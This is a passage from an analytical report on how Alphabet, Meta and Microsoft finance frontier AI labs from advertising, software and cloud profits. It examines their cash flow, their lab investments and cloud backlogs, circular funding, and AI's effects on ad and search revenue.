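The capital expenditure figures include repayments on finance leases, long rentals that work much like loans. Over the year, capital expenditure rose by 80% and operating cash flow by 9%. Advertising still covered 94% of the quarter's capital expenditure, while Alphabet's operating cash flow covered 82% of its own.

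In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by state attorneys general that its apps had harmed teenagers' mental health. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes the fall in operating profit largely to the resulting charge, and the figures support this. Accounting rules make a company record the cost of a settlement when it becomes likely, even if the payments come years later. The settlement does not explain Meta's negative cash flow, though news reports mention the two together, because Meta will pay the money over the next decade. The total will be about $18 billion, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

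Riley puts the largest possible settlement total at $18.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year in ten equal instalments. If Meta paid a full year's instalment before the end of September, the settlement would explain most of the $2.1 billion by which free cash flow fell short of zero. It would not explain why free cash flow fell by nearly $13 billion in a year. Even if Meta had paid the whole $9.9 billion charge in cash during the quarter, which the ten-year schedule makes very unlikely, free cash flow without the payment would have been $7.8 billion, well below the $10.6 billion of a year earlier. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion, more than the entire fall in free cash flow.

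Meta's advertising business pays for the lab but also brings lawsuits, which could take more of that money later. On the day Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a case about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, the penalty would take about 75% of one quarter's operating cash flow. Li told analysts that more trials over harm to young people were due in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

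Meta's building programme will put far more pressure on its cash in the last quarter of 2026. The company expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, nearly double the 2025 figure. The Straits Times reports that Meta had spent just over $85 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend about $50 billion in three months to reach even the bottom of that range.

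Meta forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, at least $8 billion more than in the third quarter, because advertisers spend heavily before Christmas. On the generous assumption that all of the additional revenue arrives as cash and none goes on higher costs, operating cash flow would be between $41 billion and $44 billion, and free cash flow between about minus $5 billion and minus $19 billion. Meta might still spend less than its forecast range. It spent $6 billion less than analysts expected in the third quarter, and late deliveries could delay some payments until 2027.

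Meta can afford one quarter with a cash shortfall. Over the first nine months of 2026, its businesses brought in $96.9 billion of cash, which covered all of its capital expenditure and left more than $10 billion. At the end of September it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. The debt had not grown since June, so Meta seems to have covered the third quarter's shortfall without new long-term borrowing. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could sell to raise money, though it told analysts it had no specific plan to do so.

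### Savings from Reality Labs

Meta is also moving money to AI from Reality Labs, a division that advertising already subsidised. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that Meta would slow its investment in virtual reality to put personal AI first, and would release new virtual-reality hardware only after a major technical advance.

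The change should therefore improve Meta's finances by $3 billion to $4 billion a year, about 2% to 3% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Less than that will move from one project to the other, because Zuckerberg expects part of the improvement to come from subscriptions sold to owners of Meta's smart glasses. Reality Labs is also turning into an AI division. It is building Muse into its glasses and will soon sell the Muse Charm, a pocket device for talking to the agent. If a Reality Labs engineer switches from a headset to the Charm, they are now working on AI, but their salary still counts as a Reality Labs expense.

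Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in May (Meta, 2026), and by the end of September it had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than a year before. If each of those jobs cost $400,000 a year, which is only an illustrative guess, the cuts would save $3.2 billion annually. Adding the reduction in Reality Labs' losses would bring the total to roughly $7 billion a year, about a tenth of the increase in Meta's capital expenditure in 2026, which is around $70 billion.

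### What Meta earns from AI directly

Meta does not publish its revenue from AI products, but everything it sells apart from advertisements brought in only $1.5 billion in the third quarter. That total includes subscriptions to its assistant or agent, fees for access to its models, any sales of computing power, and all headsets and glasses. It equals 4.4% of the quarter's capital expenditure.

The true figure is much lower. Reality Labs' devices brought in $443 million of the total. The other $1.1 billion came mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to message customers on WhatsApp. Both products predate the Muse models, and together they already earned $690 million in the third quarter of 2025, when the subscriptions were mainly to Meta Verified, a paid badge for Facebook and Instagram accounts (PPC Land, *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*,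 2025). If revenue from those older products did not fall, new AI sales can have added at most about $410 million, which Meta spends on capital expenditure in little more than a day.

The comparison is harsh on a lab whose agent was only a few weeks old when the quarter ended. It is also incomplete, because Meta uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and some of the new equipment pays for itself that way. But it leaves little doubt that in late 2026 Meta was running a frontier lab with almost no sales of the lab's own products.

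### How the lab is meant to pay for itself

Zuckerberg no longer says that selling AI is outside Meta's business. On the October call, Meta (2026) set out several ways to earn money from its AI agent, Muse. Most people will use Muse for free, and businesses will pay Meta a fee on purchases that it helps arrange. Meta will charge a subscription to people who want the most advanced models or heavier use, and to companies that want Muse for their staff or to help them find customers. Users will also be able to let Muse influence which posts and advertisements they see on Meta's other apps, which would support Meta's existing advertising business.

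Early use gives the plan some support. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first month and a half, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase exceeds $200. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase a month and Meta took 3% (both assumptions are invented), the fees would come to $180 million a year, or about half a day of Meta's capital expenditure. To cover much of that spending, Muse would have to grow enormously, or Meta would have to earn much more from each user.

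Meta's existing apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and Zuckerberg believes Muse will eventually earn more. At $300 a year, Muse would need about 470 million users to match the capital expenditure planned for 2026, before running costs. That is more than the population of the United States, and people in most other countries are worth much less to advertisers and shops. Muse doesn't have to cover all of that spending, because the equipment also serves the advertising business, but the calculation shows why Zuckerberg talks about billions of users.

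Muse is expensive to run. Riley notes that Meta has not launched it worldwide because it needs so much computing power, so for now a shortage of machines limits its uptake, along with any reluctance people may feel. Zuckerberg expects to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and wants the capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. Going from 10 million users to a billion is a hundredfold increase, so if the cost per user fell only tenfold, the total bill would still be ten times what it is now. The plan depends on costs continuing to fall quickly after the first year, which Zuckerberg considers highly likely.

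He told analysts that the strength of the core business lets Meta expand Muse before it makes a profit. He directs this cross-subsidy and presents it as temporary support until the product is profitable, without promising to fund research indefinitely.

Meta also plans to sell its models to other companies. *Zuckerberg touts ‘significant’ AI opportunities as Meta launches enterprise platform* (Sunil, 2026) describes a service Meta opened in September that offers businesses its models, the Muse agent and coding tools. CJ Desai, formerly of the database company MongoDB, leads it. Zuckerberg reasons that training a model costs the same however many people use it. Each customer who pays more than they cost to serve therefore helps Meta recover the training cost. OpenAI and Anthropic work on the same principle, and Meta will have to win customers from them.

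Meta's managers have a fallback in case those customers don't come. In October 2025 they argued that Meta could use surplus computing power to improve recommendations and advertisements, or sell it to outsiders, according to a summary of that call by the investment site Longport. At worst, Meta would have built a few years too early and would grow into the capacity. This argument is reasonable for land, buildings and power connections, which last for decades, but weaker for chips, which lose value as better ones appear, even when idle. The surplus would also be hardest to sell in the slump that created it, because other companies would have spare chips too.

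## How does Microsoft pay for frontier AI?

Microsoft first used profits from Office, Windows and its cloud business, Azure, to fund an outside laboratory, OpenAI, while Google and Meta spent their advertising profits on laboratories they owned. Microsoft backed OpenAI for nearly five years before it set up a division to build its own large models.

### Paying for an outside lab

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. It put in $1 billion, and in return OpenAI made Azure its only cloud supplier. The month before the investment, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had emailed chief executive Satya Nadella that Google's work on AI worried him and that Microsoft was several years behind in large-scale machine learning. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

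Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, it announced a much larger deal, which press reports put at $10 billion. It promised $13 billion in total and had paid $11.6 billion of that by September 2025, according to the company filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. By June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion, according to CentrumXP, a Polish website that covers Microsoft.

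Some of this was computing time instead of cash. Neither company has published the split, but the news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a significant part of the deal was cloud computing. Such a credit can cost Microsoft less than its face value. For example, if Azure charges $10 for an hour of computing that costs $6 to supply (both figures are invented), a $1 billion credit costs Microsoft $600 million. The saving disappears when Azure has no spare capacity, because Microsoft could have sold that hour to another customer for $10.

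If the reported figure for 2023 is right, Microsoft had promised OpenAI only about $3 billion before ChatGPT existed. This early funding best fits the idea of a cross-subsidy, since software profits paid for research that had few customers. The full $11.9 billion equals only 24 days of the cash that Microsoft's businesses brought in during the year to June 2026. However, Microsoft did not run OpenAI or set its budget, and OpenAI still had to raise money from other investors to fund the rest of its growth.

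### What Microsoft got in return

Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue. When a customer pays OpenAI $100, $20 goes to Microsoft. OpenAI has to pay for its computing out of the remaining $80, and some of that money also goes to Microsoft.

OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025. Investors who had held rights to a limited share of its future profits received shares in a more conventional company. The Economist's *Battle of AI business models as Google stacks up to Microsoft* sets out the terms. Microsoft got a 27% stake, kept its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue and gained the right to use all of OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but no longer had to ask Microsoft before buying computing from other suppliers. The deal valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, more than ten times what it had paid in.

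Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026 to let OpenAI work with Amazon and its cloud, AWS, CentrumXP reports. OpenAI had been buying computing from Amazon since November 2025, so the change probably mattered more for sales, because the October terms had still required OpenAI to sell developers access to its models through Azure. Microsoft was gradually giving up control while keeping its claim on OpenAI's income.

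In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, including Azure services and the revenue share. That is twice everything it had put into OpenAI since 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the following quarter, or 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft earned less than that from each of Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licences and devices for personal computers.

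These sums are revenue, and Microsoft does not publish the profit. It has to buy and run the computers that OpenAI uses. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about as much as Microsoft had charged it in an average quarter that year.

### OpenAI in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method. Each quarter, it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss as a single item below operating income, among interest and investment gains. It does not add OpenAI's sales and costs to its own.

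Microsoft also publishes an adjusted profit that leaves the item out, with a table reconciling the two. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its press release for the quarter to September 2026, shows net income of $36.6 billion, or $36.4 billion without OpenAI. The last five of these reconciliations give the following effects of OpenAI on Microsoft's net income, after tax:

| Quarter ending | Effect, in millions of dollars |
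|---|---|
| September 2025 | −3,086 |
| December 2025 | +7,583 |
| March 2026 | −14 |
| June 2026 | +480 |
| September 2026 | +207 |

The large gain in December 2025 was mainly what accountants call a dilution gain, and none of it came from profit at OpenAI. Suppose an investor owns 40% of a laboratory with net assets of $10 billion, so the investor's books value the stake at $4 billion. Other investors then put in $20 billion for new shares, which reduces the first investor's stake to 30%. The laboratory now has net assets of $30 billion, so the 30% stake is valued at $9 billion. The first investor records a gain of $5 billion, although it has sold nothing and received no cash.

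OpenAI had projected a large loss for 2026, so the small gains that year are not evidence that it had stopped losing money. New investment in OpenAI may have produced further dilution gains that cancelled out Microsoft's share of the losses.

Before the restructuring, Microsoft's results showed its share of OpenAI's losses, which was $3.1 billion after tax relief in the September 2025 quarter. Windows Central repeats an estimate that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion that quarter, which appears to be the $3.1 billion divided by Microsoft's 27% stake. At the tax rate Microsoft applied to its OpenAI results for the full year, its share before tax was about $4.1 billion, which would imply a loss nearer $15 billion. Both estimates are rough, because the 27% stake dates from after the quarter ended.

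That $4.1 billion, plus the losses of $1.5 billion and $4.8 billion that Microsoft recorded in its two previous financial years, comes to $10.3 billion. By September 2025, Microsoft had therefore charged nearly nine tenths of the money it had paid into OpenAI against its profits. A year later, the same investment looked like a great success. Outsiders can't learn much from either result about how much research Microsoft could afford, because the losses were not new payments and the gains were not cash.

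The accounting also makes Microsoft's main business look better than its relationship with OpenAI as a whole. Microsoft's revenue and operating income include OpenAI's payments but exclude Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, which result partly from OpenAI's spending on Azure. Microsoft's adjusted profit also includes the payments and excludes the losses, yet for the June 2026 quarter it included a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's investment in Anthropic.

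### Microsoft's own models

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, to form a division called Microsoft AI. An obvious reason was Microsoft's dependence on one supplier. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that Nadella gave another in October 2025, telling analysts, "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability", because that would set Microsoft apart in the long run. The restructuring that month also allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, without OpenAI. Earlier terms had restricted this.

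Microsoft's first results from building its own models were modest. It trained MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $450 million, little more than a day of Microsoft's capital expenditure at the time. That autumn, The Economist judged that Microsoft's model-building would need years to become truly competitive.

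By July 2026 the division had a much longer list. On that month's call with analysts, Microsoft (2026) described more than a dozen new models for images, voice, transcription, coding and security, along with MAI Thinking 1, its first reasoning model. Most of the benefits Nadella listed were savings:

- In Excel, MAI-Code-1-Flash matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a much lower cost.
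- MAI-Voice-2-Flash reduced the cost of graphics chips in Dynamics 365, a set of business applications, by 89%.
- MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, working within a larger system of agents, finds security flaws better than Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost.

The security system sends about 90% of its tasks to Microsoft's small model and the rest to a frontier model. Developers using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, can choose between the cheap in-house model and the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's own research mostly produces cheaper models to replace frontier models on tasks that don't need them. This research can pay for itself even without outside sales, because each task Microsoft moves to its own models makes its products cheaper to run.

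Microsoft has not published a budget for the division. Its total research and development expense was $35.6 billion in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). This includes AI training, but also the engineers who work on Windows, Office and everything else, and a write-down at Xbox. The total expense rose by only 9%, and fell from 12% of revenue to 11%.

Microsoft almost certainly spends much less than Google on developing its own general models, which it can do because it has rights to OpenAI's. As a rough comparison, Alphabet reported $7.7 billion in shared AI development and head-office costs for the September 2026 quarter. Microsoft's entire research and development expense averaged $8.9 billion a quarter over the previous year, so matching Alphabet would have taken nearly all of it.

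### The quarter to September 2026

Microsoft had more cash left over than either of the other two companies, although it spent heavily. The three companies' results for the quarter, in billions of dollars:

| | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 | 92.3 |
| Operating income | 40.6 | 13.0 | 45.9 |
| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 | 18.6 |

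Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. That still left $8.4 billion, while Alphabet was raising new money.

The difference arises mainly because Microsoft keeps more of each dollar of revenue as operating income, about 50 cents against Alphabet's 32. Business software is very profitable, and the segment that contained Office and LinkedIn earned $83.9 billion on revenue of $140.0 billion in the year to June, a margin of 60%. Restraint does not explain the difference, because Microsoft's capital expenditure was a higher proportion of revenue than Alphabet's, 49% against 40%.

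Microsoft also gets paid early. It generally bills business customers annually, at the start of each contract year, and at the end of June it had billed or received $75.7 billion that it had not yet earned as revenue. More customers sign long contracts in the June quarter than in any other, so some of the cash from those bills probably arrived between July and September. By contrast, changes in working capital reduced Alphabet's cash that quarter.

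### Rented data centres

Microsoft rents many of its data centres, so it pays for them over years rather than upfront. Its capital expenditure includes the value of new finance leases, which resemble loans, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent.

In the June 2026 quarter, Microsoft reported capital expenditure of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Its free cash flow was $19.6 billion, because Microsoft subtracts only the cash payments from its operating cash flow of $55.4 billion. Subtracting all $41 billion would have left $14.4 billion, about a quarter less.

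Microsoft also lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, starting in July 2026. Under American rules, a lease that covers about three quarters or more of a building's remaining life normally counts as a finance lease. A 15-year lease on a new data centre now covers only 60% of the building's assumed life instead of all of it, so many future leases will count as operating leases, which are excluded from capital expenditure. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told analysts in July that this reduced the capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, but that Microsoft's underlying plans had not changed.

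The change therefore makes Microsoft's capital expenditure look smaller beside its rivals', but it produces no cash. Microsoft's free cash flow already excluded the value of new finance leases. Rent on operating leases reduces operating cash flow as Microsoft pays it, and Hood said rising rent was already holding cash flow back.

At the end of June, Microsoft owed $443.5 billion in future lease payments, including interest, of which $32.4 billion was due within a year. The total was nearly ten times the principal of its long-term debt, which was $46.1 billion.

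### Late deliveries and other payments

Part of the quarter's surplus may be temporary. In July, Hood forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion, but Microsoft spent $45.2 billion. She attributed the shortfall partly to other companies delivering capacity late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

Even if Microsoft had paid another $5 billion in cash, its free cash flow would have been $13.6 billion. If Microsoft was going to lease the late capacity, on-time delivery would have barely changed free cash flow. Delays therefore explain at most a fifth of the $27.7 billion gap in free cash flow between Microsoft and Alphabet. Hood expects capital expenditure of more than $50 billion in the December quarter, but still expects positive free cash flow for the financial year to June 2027.

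A full year gives a less comfortable picture than one quarter. Microsoft's cash flows in the year to June 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 182.9 |
| Property and equipment | −115.9 |
| Other investing | −23.6 |
| Dividends, buybacks, debt repayment and other financing | −52.5 |
| Change in cash | −9.1 |

Microsoft's free cash flow for the year was $67.0 billion. That figure excludes other investing, where spending jumped mainly because of payments to help Microsoft obtain components. Those payments are part of the building programme, just as spending on servers is. After all its investing, Microsoft had $43.4 billion left, almost exactly what it returned to shareholders.

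Microsoft could therefore pay for the whole programme without outside money, and it spent the remainder on dividends and buybacks rather than saving it for research. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion over the year.

### Is it a subsidy?

Most of Microsoft's spending looks like that of a cloud business buying equipment for its customers. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure's revenue grew by 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion in the September quarter, the first time Microsoft had published the figure in dollars. Hood says that demand still exceeds supply. In the year to June, customers other than frontier AI labs provided nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue, which includes online versions of Office.

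The cloud business also makes money after depreciation on its equipment. The segment that contained Azure had operating income of $57.0 billion that year, a margin of 41%. But its cost of revenue rose by 44% while revenue rose by 30%, and most of the depreciation on the latest purchases is still to come. Some of this investment could become an unplanned subsidy if customers leave.

Without Azure, Microsoft's other two segments would have earned $98.3 billion before tax, less than the $115.9 billion the company spent on property and equipment. This comparison is harsher on Microsoft than on Google, because Microsoft would not need most of the data centres included in that spending if it did not have Azure.

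Microsoft's subsidy for frontier AI is much smaller than its capital expenditure. It consists of the early money for OpenAI and whatever Microsoft now spends on its own models beyond what they save or earn. Some of the chips Microsoft buys also go to its researchers. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that roughly half of the company's $34.9 billion of capital expenditure in the September 2025 quarter went on replacing old equipment and on processors for Azure customers, Microsoft's own products and research by its product teams. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, did not say how much went on research.

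Microsoft's software profits could easily support a much larger research budget. The company has so far put most of its money into renting computers to others, including the two labs whose frontier models it relies on. Those labs pay Microsoft from their own sales and their investors' money, so Microsoft avoids much of the cost of frontier research.

Any future subsidy will be harder to trace. In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft replaced its three segments with two and combined Azure and the business versions of Office in one called Agents and Infra. It now publishes Azure's revenue but not its profit. If AI equipment starts to lose money, Office profits could cover the loss within the same segment.

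## Do advertising and cloud profits depend on the uptake of AI?

The case for the cross-subsidy assumes that Google, Meta and Microsoft have profits that would survive a slow uptake of AI. Advertising and office software were profitable long before ChatGPT, and most of their profits would survive one. Cloud profits are less secure, because AI developers buy a large and growing share of cloud computing.

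### How much of the cloud's growth is AI?

Google Cloud's growth accelerated during 2026. Its revenue was 63% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, according to the news site Capital Brief, 82% higher in the second and 103% higher in the third, when it reached $30.7 billion. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), held in October, Google's managers had already named AI revenue as a key driver of the cloud's growth. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited the second quarter's growth to demand for AI infrastructure and "AI solutions".

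Google Cloud first reported an operating profit in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so Google had no earlier cloud profits to spend on AI research. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud earned 22% of the combined profit of Alphabet's two main segments, up from 10% a year earlier, and accounted for 57% of the increase in that profit over the year. Some of Google Cloud's profit would have come without AI, since a cloud business earns more as it fills its data centres.

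Microsoft's position is more mixed because its cloud was well established before the boom. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the September 2026 quarter, an increase of about $10.8 billion. Bishop reported $10 billion from OpenAI for the same quarter, which was $4 billion more than in an average quarter of the previous financial year. If Microsoft counts nearly all of that money as Azure revenue, OpenAI supplied up to 30% of Azure's sales and probably more than a third of its growth.

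Microsoft's AI business depends even more on OpenAI than the company as a whole does. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. On that estimate, Microsoft's AI revenue in the September quarter would have been about $14 billion, or 15% of its total revenue. Microsoft could therefore lose its AI customers and still be a very large software company.

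### What the labs have promised to pay

The labs account for much more of Microsoft's future sales than of its current sales. In January 2026, three months after OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, Amy Hood told analysts that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog.

Anthropic has made a smaller commitment. Herrera reports that it must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, according to its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has to pay that minimum even if it uses less. The minimum averages about $6.8 billion a year.

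Microsoft's backlog had reached $677 billion by September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*). That is an increase of about $286 billion. The two labs' promises, all made after September 2025, total $294.9 billion, slightly more than the increase. OpenAI had used some of its $250 billion by September 2026, so other customers did add to the backlog, but probably not much.

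OpenAI accounted for 45% of the earlier $625 billion backlog, or $281 billion. If it had used $20 billion of that by September 2026 and signed nothing new, it would still have owed 39% of the backlog at that time. Adding Anthropic's minimum, if all of it was already in the total, gives a rough estimate of 45% for the two labs' share.

Google's backlog has grown even faster. It stood at $155 billion for the cloud alone in September 2025 and passed $460 billion the following March, after nearly doubling in one quarter. By September 2026 Alphabet's total was $567.7 billion, nearly all of it for the cloud. The amount added in the first quarter of 2026 was about eleven times Google Cloud's revenue for that quarter. Ordinary corporate customers are unlikely to have signed so much in three months, so most of it probably came from a few very large contracts.

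Anthropic is the most likely source of a large part of Google's cloud backlog, which is about $570 billion. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars to use up to one million of Google's TPUs. The size of the backlog suggests that Google has since signed much larger contracts, but the total does not show how much Anthropic owes.

These contracts give Google and Microsoft some protection, because the labs will still have to pay for the computing they have ordered if companies and consumers lose interest in AI next year. But the labs can pay only with money from their own customers or from investors, and both would be harder to find in a slump. A lab that cannot pay will want to renegotiate, so the contracts delay the cloud companies' exposure to weak uptake but do not remove it.

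### When the supplier is also the investor

Some of the labs' money comes from the cloud companies themselves. This makes cloud profits look more like independent income than they are, as the imaginary company Harbour can illustrate:

1. Harbour pays $5 billion for new shares in an AI lab.
2. The lab uses the $5 billion to rent Harbour's computers.
3. Supplying the computing costs Harbour $3 billion.
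4. Harbour reports $5 billion of cloud revenue and $2 billion of operating profit.

No outside customer has paid anything. Harbour has $3 billion less cash than before and owns shares that it records at $5 billion. Buying the shares does not reduce its operating profit, because accountants treat the purchase as an investment. If the lab later fails, Harbour will have to write off the shares and record a $5 billion loss. Over the whole period it will have lost $3 billion, but its cloud division will have reported a profit.

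In a 2025 report on the AI market, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud companies recover their investments in labs through circular spending and shares of the labs' revenue. It also argues that the cloud companies benefit both if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, because their own costs fall. This argument leaves out the possibility that demand falls short of expectations after a cloud company has bought the chips.

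A large part of Microsoft's income from OpenAI was once Microsoft's own money coming back, but little of it is now. Microsoft paid OpenAI about $0.3 billion in the nine months to June 2026 and received $24.1 billion from it in the year to June. Most of that $24.1 billion must have come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders.

Microsoft's investment in Anthropic also covers little of that lab's contract. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, which is 11% of the $44.9 billion that Anthropic now has to spend on Microsoft's computing, so Anthropic will have to get the rest from other sources.

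Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, is a clearer case of a customer that Google partly owns. A contract with Crux makes up $16.8 billion, or 3%, of Alphabet's backlog, Rijo reports. Google also invests in Anthropic, which buys Google's chips and cloud services. Alphabet put $20.4 billion into private companies in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers more than AI labs and does not show how much came back as cloud revenue.

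Circular funding is harder to measure when several investors put money into a lab that spends it with several suppliers, some of which are also investors. Even if Microsoft invests almost nothing in OpenAI, its sales to OpenAI still depend partly on whether other investors remain optimistic about AI. This dependence matters more for the cross-subsidy than whether Microsoft's own money returns to it. Google and Microsoft cannot count on profits from the labs to protect them from a loss of confidence in AI, because it would reduce those profits too.

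### What AI adds to advertising

Advertising can also depend on AI even if nobody outside the company adopts it. Suppose Meta starts using a new AI model to choose which advertisement to show each Instagram user. A shoe company pays Meta $10 for each sale, and the same number of advertisements now produces 105 sales a month instead of 100. Meta earns $1,050 from the shoe company instead of $1,000, although the shoppers have not taken up a chatbot and the shoe company may not know that the software has changed.

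In July 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta's new AI system for recommending advertisements had produced roughly 5% more conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. Meta also said that better recommendations of posts and videos had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6%, which gave it more chances to show advertisements.

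Meta's researchers published a more detailed test that year in a paper called *Improving Generative Ads Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model, AdLlama, to write advertisements, using data on how well earlier advertisements had performed. In a ten-week experiment with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 versions of advertisements, they gave some advertisers AdLlama and others an older model that had learned by imitating good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per showing of an advertisement.

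Because Meta ran the two models at the same time, a stronger economy or a busy shopping season cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not show how much Meta's revenue rose, because an advertiser with a fixed monthly budget may get more clicks without spending more. Both groups used AI, so the result measures the value of a better model over an older one. Unlike the software that selects advertisements, this tool depends on advertisers accepting its suggestions.

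Meta's advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, as it showed 14% more advertisements and charged 10% more for each. Better AI can raise both numbers, but so can new users, more space for advertisements and stronger competition among advertisers. AI may therefore account for some of the growth, but these totals don't show how much.

Google makes similar claims for its own tools. In 2025 it said that advertisers who turned on AI Max, a set of AI features for search campaigns, typically got 14% more conversions at a similar cost per conversion. It also said that AI Overviews, the summaries it places above ordinary search results, increased searches by over 10% for the types of queries that show these summaries. Google chose which figures to publish, and advertisers who turn on a new tool may differ from those who don't, so these figures are weaker evidence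 than Meta's experiment.

The models behind these gains are mostly specialised systems for ranking and writing ads, and they do not need to be frontier models. Meta could stop trying to build the best general model and still keep much of the improvement in its advertising. This weakens the suggestion that frontier research already pays for itself through advertising. It also means that a disappointing frontier model would do little harm to the advertising profits that fund the next one.

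### What AI takes away from search

AI may also reduce profits in Google's search business. Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%. Gerut quotes David Wagner, a fund manager, on investors' fear of AI "cannibalizing the franchise".

Search revenue is still growing, but if it had kept growing by 19%, it would have been about $4 billion higher in the third quarter, a difference equal to 8% of Alphabet's capital expenditure.

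Google's filing shows where the slowdown came from. The average price of a click on an advertisement rose by 4%, the same rate as over the first nine months. The number of clicks rose by 8%, compared with 11% over the nine months, which implies growth of about 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. Advertisers were therefore not bidding less for each click. People were clicking on advertisements less often than the earlier trend would suggest. (Google's count also includes clicks in Gmail, Maps and its app store.)

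Yet Pichai told analysts that the number of searches had grown at its fastest rate in five years, and he credited Google's AI features, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Google has not published the growth rate. Since searches were growing faster than before and clicks more slowly, the number of clicks per search must have been rising more slowly or falling faster than before.

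Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told analysts that AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with Google's search engine, earned less than ordinary search and that this had contributed to the slowdown. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, notes that Schindler did not call it the only cause. In 2025 Google had said that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as searches without them, so the problem seems to be the conversational format more than AI answers in general.

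Follow-up questions may also increase the number of searches without giving advertisers more sales to compete for. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Pichai said that a significant portion of AI Mode searches led to a follow-up question, and that daily AI Mode searches per American user had doubled since launch. If Google counts each follow-up as a search, a person who asks five questions before buying one pair of shoes adds five searches but only one sale.

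Landymore (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*. He cites *The New York Times*, which quoted a marketer who had cut one client's monthly search advertising spending from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to streaming and Reddit. The newspaper also reported that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time.

One client's budget is weak evidence against a business whose quarterly revenue had risen by almost $7 billion in a year. Search's share of Alphabet's revenue fell below half mainly because Google Cloud grew. If cloud revenue had not changed over the year and all else had been the same, search's share would have risen slightly, from 55% to 57%.

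Investors took the slowdown seriously, and Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% the next day. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, found little to support later suggestions on some websites that Google might be retreating from AI Mode. Those suggestions followed a single user's report that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his search bar. In the same week, Google expanded AI Mode advertising to ten more countries. It is also introducing advertisements that can appear during longer conversations.

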